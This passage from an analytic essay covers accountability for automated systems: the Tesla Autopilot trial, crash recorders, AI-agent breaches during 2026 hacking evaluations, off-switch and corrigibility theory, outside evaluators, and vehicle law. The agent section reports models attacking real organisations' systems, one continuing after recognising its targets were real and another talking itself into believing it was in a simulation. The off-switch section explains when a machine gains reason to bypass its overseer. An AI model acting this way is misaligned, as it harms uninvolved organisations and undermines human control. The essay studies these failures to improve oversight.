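Both sides thought the video helped them. Tesla argued that it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that the car had not warned him the road was ending. They also argued that separate log data would show that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away.

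The difference between 170 and 350 feet determines whether the car could have stopped in time. A car travelling at 62 miles an hour needs about 180 feet to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Even immediate braking at 170 feet would have left the car moving at about 15 miles an hour. A warning at 350 feet would have given a driver nearly two seconds to react and still stop. Neither figure excuses McGee, because an attentive driver would not have needed a warning about a stop sign and the end of the road.

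The data also made it harder to say who was in control. A defence expert testified that McGee had overridden Autopilot for the 75 seconds before the crash. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) said he had done this by pressing the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. But pressing the accelerator overrides only Autopilot's control of speed, so Autopilot may still have been steering.

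The plaintiffs challenged Tesla's design, arguing that the company should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored them with a camera instead of checking for hands on the wheel, and made the emergency braking respond to hazards outside the lane. Tesla replied that its car met or exceeded industry standards, that the company had warned drivers, and that McGee had never read the manual.

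In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, who had settled separately. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed Benavides's estate $19.5 million and both plaintiffs together $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Unlike the criminal courts that dealt with the Tempe crash, this jury had to consider the driver and the company together.

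Tesla blames much of the verdict on the argument over data. Three witnesses testified only about that issue. Bloom ruled that it was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla's complaint is fair, since jurors may have punished it for a cover-up that the judge had not found. But an unbroken chain of custody would have kept most of this dispute out of the courtroom.

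Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In its earlier motion, Tesla had argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to about $43 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against any punitive damages because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief against the verdict, saying it would impose a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

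### Recorders, copies and access

One remedy is to require every automated car to keep its own record. UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 rule for systems that drive a car within its lane, requires a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It records when and why the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or begins stopping the car by itself. It also logs detected collisions and the driver's overrides. The data must survive a serious crash, and investigators must be able to read them through a standard connector. With such a recorder, the Florida investigator would not have needed Tesla's technician to learn whether the driver had overridden the system.

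China has a similar mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. It also requires data about the car's surroundings near the time of a collision.

A log of this kind would have quickly revealed Cruise's omission, because it would have recorded a collision followed by a new manoeuvre. But the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. The UN and Chinese rules also cover systems that take over the driving, whereas Autopilot legally left McGee in charge. A driver-assistance system can therefore steer a car into a crash without having to have one of these recorders.

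*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, proposes that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data, including the system's decisions. In aviation, an accident investigation authority takes charge of the recorders after a crash, not the airline or manufacturer. If only the manufacturer could open a robot's recorder, more evidence would be preserved, but the manufacturer would still control that evidence.

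When a car uploads its crash data to the manufacturer, it could also send a copy to a regulator or a neutral archive. Somebody would have to pay for the storage and protect the privacy of passengers and passers-by. A cheaper method is to send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. With a fingerprint, the plaintiffs in Florida could have shown in 2023 that a snapshot existed. But a fingerprint cannot restore a deleted file or show that the car recorded everything it should have.

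Investigators also need a legal right to the data while it is still useful. UN Regulation 157 leaves access to national law, so how easily police can get data from the same recorder may depend on the country. Penalties for withholding information can also help, provided regulators have some way of finding out that a company has done so. Britain has made it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information about automated vehicles.

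Better access would still not make every record equally informative.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped log of the UN kind | Whether the automation was on, when it requested a takeover and when the driver overrode it | What the car detected |
| Snapshot with sensor data | What the car detected and the path it planned | Why the software chose that path |
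| The same software, run again on the recorded data | Whether different readings or code would have changed the result | Why the company chose that design |
| Design documents and sworn testimony | Who knew about a limitation and accepted it | Anything that nobody wrote down or admits |

The UN log gives times only to about the nearest second, and McGee's car travelled 91 feet in one second. The log can show that a system signalled the driver to take over, but not whether the driver noticed or had a realistic chance to respond.

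Finding out why the software acted as it did is harder. Much of it may consist of machine-learning models, and a person cannot read the reason for a decision in their stored calculations. Investigators can learn a good deal by running the software again, as they did after the loss of Ariane 5, and changing one input at a time. They need the exact version that was in the car and equipment that can run it, and the manufacturer usually has both. Exponent traced the Cruise car's movement to a misread collision and a map error, but Cruise removed confidential business information from Exponent's analysis before publishing it.

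Before McGee got into the car, engineers had decided that Tesla's emergency braking would cover only hazards in the car's lane. No recording of the crash could show why, so a court has to learn the reason from the engineers and the documents they left.

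## AI agents: one test environment and one off switch

After the Key Largo crash, Tesla held the best record of what its car had done. Companies that develop AI agents are in a similar position. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the agents. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations. The company managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

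Developers test how well a model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs before release. They often turn off some existing safeguards during these tests to measure what the model can do without them. The agent attacks a mock network, and safety depends on keeping the agent isolated from outside computers. If that isolation fails, little besides the model's own training prevents it from breaking into someone's real database.

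### One contractor, four laboratories

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three breaches, all involving test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that builds mock networks for models to attack. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) reported a breach from the same firm's tests, and Meta confirmed another. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google had three, and Irregular has said that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue.

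This was a common-cause failure. The four competing companies each had their own models and safety staff, but all relied on one supplier to seal the test environment. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the episode is therefore more about managing a supplier than about laboratories losing control of their models.

That explains the cause well, but the models also behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped when it realised that its target was real, and Google says its Gemini model stopped in all three cases. Better isolation would have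 prevented all of these breaches, but it would not change what Opus 4.7 does when it knows that a system belongs to somebody else.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, traces the issue to a single test scenario, in which an invented company's name happened to match a real web address. Anthropic describes three different scenarios. The matching name can explain only one of them, so the open internet connection matters more than the name.

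### Three months without an alarm

Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April and Google's from May, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from another test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Irregular had no part in that incident (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), but the incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found the three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations.

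| Company | How it learned of its breaches | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, from the company |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August, from the company |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | Early August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Irregular gives a reasonable explanation for the delay. Logs from a hacking test are full of attacks by design, and the breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If Anthropic had read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts without error, it would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. For a 95 per cent chance, it would have had to read more than 55,000.

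Spot checks were therefore almost useless, but monitoring outside connections would have been much easier. If an environment is supposed to have no internet access, any such connection is a fault, and an alarm can detect it without anyone having to judge whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports the view that somebody should have monitored outside traffic and stopped the tests at once.

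The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that summer and caught it much sooner. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a test that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond the mock network they were allowed to attack. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. On 3 August they told OpenAI, whose model accounted for two of the 19 events.

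### Dividing the blame

OpenAI attributed its breach to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Irregular attributed the clash of names to a human oversight and wrote that models had targeted the real company without being instructed to. Anthropic accepted more of the blame. It said that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the tests as they ran, and that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This promise about future conduct does not settle who should pay for the damage.

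Irregular could have prevented the harm by sealing the environment, and Anthropic could have prevented it by testing the seal before putting a model inside, so neither was a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. The harder problem is that the organisations they harmed had no part in the tests and may have had no contract with either company. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victim was considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch, and none answered.

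The contractor's position also slowed disclosure. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, although it had already told Google. It later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' public statements. Google had decided it didn't need to make a public statement because its model had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. A supplier may have good reasons to respect its clients' confidence, but Irregular knew how far the fault extended and left it to each client to tell the public.

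### Australia finds out by email

A breach in Australia involving an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending did lead to a public hearing. The reports do not connect the breach with Irregular. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The company took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and did so by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

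The agency's staff found the email about 35 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had learned to give notice even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents.

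OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company warn the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. The company had taken 83 days to give notice of the Medicare breach. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

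The committee was a forum in Bovens's sense, but it had little influence over who appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The consequences are still uncertain. The government set up a task force, ordered a rapid review and began to consider whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI supports. Information Age expects dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

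### Switches that work without the agent's help

Both organizations stopped their agents quickly once they found a problem. Anthropic halted its tests the same day, and AISI took about an hour, after up to three days of undetected activity. An instant off switch would have saved Anthropic almost no time and AISI about one hour out of roughly 73.

Some off switches take away something the agent needs. An operator can cut power to the computer that runs it, cancel its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses to enter other services), or block its network connection. These methods do not require the agent to cooperate, but each is incomplete. Cutting one computer's power does not stop a copy on another. An agent without credentials can still use anything open to the public, and an agent without a network connection can keep working on the machine it runs on.

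An operator can also instruct the agent to stop. This lets the agent finish saving a file or undo a half-finished transaction, whereas a power cut may leave either one incomplete. But the shutdown then depends on the model, just as the warehouse truck's stop button depended on the computer that might freeze. Only one of the three Claude models stopped when they came across evidence that they should, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Nobody had ordered them to stop, so this tested their own judgement, and a direct order might well have worked better.

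A sensible design uses both a stop request and a separate shutdown system. The operator asks the agent to stop, and if it is still running after, say, ten seconds, the separate system cancels its credentials and disconnects it. The agent must not have permission to change that system or its timer.

Even a perfect off switch cannot undo what an agent has already done. One Claude model published harmful software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Switching off the model would not have removed it. The registry's own security system, which belonged to somebody outside the test, did that.

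### The off-switch game

If a machine can interfere with its own off switch, it matters whether it has a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, examines this question using a model of a robot considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it intends to do and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain whether the human would value the action.

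Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, with zero for being switched off. A human who knows $U$ and never makes a mistake will allow the action only if $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth at least as much to the robot as either alternative, because

$$E[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(E[U],0).$$

The left side is the average value once the human has replaced every bad outcome with zero. The right side is the value of the better option, either acting at once or switching off. The two sides are equal if the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad, so its reason to leave the switch alone comes from its uncertainty.

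Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times20=4$. If a reliable human can veto it, the bad outcome becomes zero and waiting is worth 8. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e)\times10-0.2e\times20=8-12e.$$

This falls below 4 once $e$ exceeds one third. From then on, the robot serves the human better by ignoring her.

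The supervisor's two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, as missed and false stops do on a rocket. If she blocks good actions with probability $v$ and allows bad ones with probability $m$, waiting for her decision is worth $8-8v-4m$ to the robot. If she approves everything, the robot gets 4, the same as it would without her. If she catches every bad action but also blocks 60 per cent of the good ones, it gets only 3.2, so a robot of this kind has more reason to avoid an overcautious supervisor than an overly permissive one.

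The limit on her errors also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

These figures depend on what the robot believes, and it may be wrong. A robot that is mistakenly 99 per cent sure would have a reason to bypass a supervisor who errs only 3 per cent of the time. This is probably the model's most serious weakness, because a stop is most useful when the machine is confident and mistaken. Mythos 5's mistake was factual, about whether its surroundings were real, but the effect was similar. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) raises a related objection by showing that the robot's reason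 to obey can disappear if its designers made an error in the set of goals it considers possible.

Another assumption is that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues let the human and the machine each see things the other cannot. The machine may then do best by avoiding shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational, because it can sometimes tell that she would stop a good action for lack of information. This conclusion makes sense if the machine's information is right and it shares her goals, but a human who can't verify either would be unwise to accept it.

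The game also assigns no penalty to waiting. At 99 per cent confidence, a reliable veto adds only 0.2 to the payoff, so any delay that lowers the payoff by more than that outweighs the benefit. An agent that takes hundreds of steps cannot stop for approval at each one. Robotaxis in San Francisco stalled when too many of them sent requests at once. In the breaches, nobody was watching the tests closely enough to use a veto.

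Finally, the theorem's result depends on someone building a machine with this kind of uncertainty about what people want. Developers do not train language models to maximise a known $U$ under a stated probability distribution, so the theorem cannot guarantee how a language model will treat its off switch. It still helps designers by identifying conditions under which a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off.

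### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues examined the more demanding problem of designing a corrigible system, which cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even if its own goals are wrong. They wanted such a system to obey its shutdown button, not deceive or manipulate the people who control it, keep its safety measures working, and build the same behaviour into any program it creates.

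Most goals give a system a reason to stay on. If an agent expects to score 100 by finishing its task and zero if somebody presses the off switch, it gains by preventing the press, for instance by hiding a problem that would alarm its operators. If the developers instead award 200 for an orderly shutdown, the agent gains by getting somebody to press the switch, perhaps by frightening them.

Designers could try to make the result worth exactly 100 to the agent whether or not someone presses the button. This approach, called utility indifference, removes the agent's direct reason to prevent or cause the press. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, or to make sure that programs it writes obey one. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

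This argument concerns an idealised agent that calculates its score, so it may not apply to a language model trained to accept shutdown as one habit among many. Such training may work, and the fact that the newest Claude model stopped is a small piece of evidence that it does. But training does not prove how a model will behave in situations the developers never tried, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled experiment. Until somebody can show that a model is reliably corrigible, it is safer to use a switch that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

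### Who should hold the switch

If one person holds the off switch, she can act within seconds without calling a meeting, and investigators will know whom to question afterward. But she could be asleep, misread the situation, or obey someone impersonating her manager. She might also use her control of the switch for her own purposes, for example by leaving a faulty agent running to protect a product launch.

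A second officer who can stop the system covers for the first one's absences, but also gives an impostor a second person to fool. One way to limit the damage is to let either officer stop the agent but require both to restart it. An impostor who fooled one officer could then interrupt a test, which is usually only a nuisance, but could not restart a dangerous agent. This arrangement suits test environments better than services that people depend on. If a hospital uses an agent to order medicines, a false stop may hurt patients, so the officers need a narrower switch that can disconnect one tool or account.

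The developer can usually stop the most agents, because it controls the model and the computers that run it. It also has the most to lose from stopping them. A business customer can switch off only its own agents, and a government may have no off switch. Services Australia could repair its portal, but it could not have stopped an agent it did not know about.

American lawmakers from both parties have introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, StartupCafe reports. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down, limit or suspend their models. Lawmakers would also have to decide who can order a developer to use the switch and what proof they need, because otherwise a developer could comply with the requirement and still refuse to stop its model.

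### Outside evaluators as a second party

After the breaches, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside experts work inside their companies, and leading laboratories signed a White House accord promising independent auditors. Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In October it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

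Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and it also gets laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

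These terms are better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an earlier company document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked that review, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, a much broader right than the one it described for the embedded team, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the new evaluator programme and defended the cuts because the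 details could help others go faster.

METR still disagreed with Anthropic despite the cuts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company is unlikely to publish that about itself, so the second party's review was useful. But readers have to trust METR's judgement where they cannot see the evidence.

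An evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a weaker claim to independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with such ties should do this work.

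Evaluators also depend on the company's own records, as the DMV does with Waymo's. METR's staff work inside the company's building and can ask employees what is missing, but there are only six of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

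Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Those examiners belong to a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is there by agreement. Neither Infobae nor CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions any authority to halt a test or a training run. Under the published terms, METR can make Anthropic more accountable but does not share control of the off switch. Giving METR that authority would be most useful for tests with safeguards turned off, because a pause delays work by a few days at most, while failing to stop a test when needed can harm people who never agreed to take part.

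Relying on METR everywhere would also repeat the mistake made with Irregular, another outside specialist. Several laboratories trusted Irregular, and one fault there reached all four. METR worked on the inquiry into OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and has been investigating Anthropic's three breaches. Using several evaluators would reduce the risk of a shared fault, although separate experts can overlook the same thing, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. The laboratories could at least have one firm build a test environment and another check its isolation before any model runs in it.

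## British, German and EU law: naming who must answer

When AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, the companies behind the tests gave different accounts of who was at fault, and the harmed organisations had no obvious party to pursue. Lawmakers can decide before an accident who must answer for it. Britain and Germany have done this for self-driving vehicles. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the companies that make certain high-risk AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

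### Britain: a company in place of the driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene. Every authorised vehicle must always have an authorised self-driving entity, probably the carmaker or the developer of its driving software. This entity must keep the vehicle up to that standard. It must have a good reputation and sound finances and be competent to do the job, and its name appears in a public register.

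The Act provides for licensed operators to oversee "no-user-in-charge" journeys, in which nobody on board is in a position to drive. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, so a robotaxi company would need this licence for its remote assistance. One company could hold both roles.

If an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can fine the entity responsible for it, order that entity to prevent a repeat, or make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". A company whose cars illegally blocked streets, as Waymo's stopped cars did during San Francisco's blackout, might therefore have to compensate the drivers stuck behind them.

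A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user in charge". That person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but must still be fit and qualified to drive. This is because the car may issue a transition demand, a request to take over within a set time. The immunity ends when that time runs out, but the car must still deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. If it fails to, the person keeps the immunity for what follows. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, leaving the car illegally parked, or tampering with it so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

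These rules would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, because Uber's test car needed someone to watch it and so could not have qualified as self-driving. But the Act does prevent a common confusion over who is responsible, because anyone who has to watch the road is the driver, and a company answers for the driving when nobody has to.

The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it requires. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. These offences cover conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its report on the San Francisco incident.

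Senior managers who consent to the offence are guilty too. The government may also require a company to nominate one person as responsible for its information. If the information is false, the nominee is guilty unless they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions. This applies even if the company avoids conviction by proving its own diligence. Nominees have to agree to the role, but a junior employee who accepted it could easily become a moral crumple zone. The law would work better if the nominee had the authority to see test results and delay a submission.

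Most of this is not yet in operation. The government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and the official consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), opened only on 17 June. Lightwood (2026) announced it to Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Two days later, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) pointed out that the list of automated vehicles that ministers could draw up under an older law, from 2018, was still empty.

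Some parts of the UK regime have moved faster. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May and that the government expected the first pilot services to carry passengers later in the year. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market vehicles that the government has not listed or authorised. The ban should make it harder for companies to encourage drivers to relax while the drivers remain legally responsible. Carrilho gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

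### Germany: a person with a switch

Germany amended its road traffic law three years earlier. According to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), the amendments took effect on 28 July 2021 and let vehicles drive without a driver in approved areas, provided that a technical supervisor can intervene from outside. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), the justice ministry's text of the law with later amendments, divides the duties among three parties:

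- The keeper, normally whoever runs the vehicle, must maintain it and make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks.
- The technical supervisor must assess the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue, approve them if they are safe, and deactivate the driving system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking, prove that its radio link is secure enough and formally declare that it meets the technical requirements.

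The supervisor must be a natural person, not a company. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly, but she and the passengers must be able to deactivate it at any time. The vehicle must then reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which the law defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. She can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

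The supervisor and the passengers therefore have separate ways to tell the vehicle to stop, but both rely on the vehicle to carry out the command. If its driving computer is faulty, both commands may fail. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle when it signals that she should, so a fault that suppresses the signal would leave her unaware of the problem.

A vehicle must also stop by itself if it loses its radio link. This protects people around a single shuttle, but it could halt a whole fleet, as reportedly happened in Wuhan. The risk of this depends largely on how strictly German regulators apply the words "safest possible place", and China's new standard raises a similar difficulty.

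The industry association Bitkom wants companies to be able to serve as supervisors, which its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) presents as a way to make supervision practical for larger fleets. This would also help accountability, because a company decides how many vehicles each employee oversees, and the employee may have no say. But then no particular person might have a duty to act when a vehicle signals for help. A law could avoid this by making the company answer for staffing and training while still requiring a named person on each shift.

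German law already permits robotaxis in principle (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026), but no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for this level of automation on 27 April 2026, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Volkswagen's Moia service in Hamburg still had safety operators on board in July (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026), and Waymo planned to start in Munich with trained staff at the wheel (Deutschlandfunk, *Waymo testet fahrerlose Taxis in München*, 2026). Nobody yet knows how German courts will judge a supervisor's decisions.

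### The EU AI Act: a stop button and two pairs of eyes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and controlling critical infrastructure. Each high-risk system has a provider, the company that develops it or puts its name on it, and usually a deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The article mentions the risk of automation bias. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

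A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, such as a face scanner on a phone. EU or national law may also waive the two-person check for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This wide exception matters because a false match can do some of its worst damage in police work.

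The second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes. Both may accept the same wrong match if they see the same blurred photograph and the same high score from the computer. Hiding the score and the first person's answer from the second person would make the checks more independent.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

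Article 2 of the Act exempts cars and other products under the EU's vehicle approval rules from most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The EU must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so Article 14 will not by itself require driverless cars to have a stop button. This exemption qualifies the Bundestag researchers' statement that the Act classes autonomous driving systems as high-risk and imposes strict documentation duties on manufacturers.

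### One failed stop command

Suppose a transport company runs driverless shuttles that it bought from a manufacturer. A remote employee sees one of them approaching a pedestrian and immediately sends a stop command. The shuttle receives the command but doesn't stop because of a fault in a supplier's software. It hits the pedestrian and breaks her leg.

The entries for Britain apply if the Act is fully in force, the manufacturer is the authorised self-driving entity and the transport company is the licensed operator. In Germany, the transport company is the keeper and the employee is the technical supervisor. Article 14 doesn't apply to the shuttle, so the last row concerns an AI program that controls a town's traffic lights. The program ignores the same kind of command, with the same result for the pedestrian.

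| Law | Who compensates the pedestrian | Who answers to a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The shuttle's insurer | The manufacturer for the driving, and the transport company for its response |
| Germany | The transport company, through its insurer | The manufacturer for the design, and the transport company for maintenance and supervision |
| EU AI Act | Nobody under this law | The program's developer for the design, and the town for its use, once the duties apply |

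CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide, explains that in Britain insurers pay civil claims from other road users under the 2018 law. The manufacturer would have to account for a vehicle that no longer met the self-driving standard, and the government could suspend the authorisation of every shuttle of that type. The transport company could reply that its employee had noticed the danger and responded, which would be a good answer unless the company knew that shuttles had previously failed to stop when commanded.

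Under the Act, a police officer can give a self-driving vehicle any order that she could give a driver, if the vehicle could reasonably be expected to receive it. A shuttle that failed to stop when ordered would break a traffic rule, just as a driver would, and the manufacturer would have to answer for it.

In Germany the pedestrian would not have to prove fault. The keeper is liable for injuries that the vehicle causes, and the only general exception is an outside event such as a natural disaster. A software fault doesn't qualify. The pedestrian could claim directly from the insurer, and the law doubles the usual limit on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries, to €10 million. The supervising employee would not be liable to the pedestrian, because supervisors are liable only for their own fault and this one acted at once.

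The pedestrian could also find out what happened to the command. The keeper must record deactivations, commands from outside the vehicle and the quality of its data connection, and anyone who needs these records for a claim over an accident can demand them. This is a big improvement on the Key Largo case, where Tesla held the most useful data and said it had none. But the records are available only if the keeper kept the log, and the log may show that the shuttle did not carry out the command without showing why.

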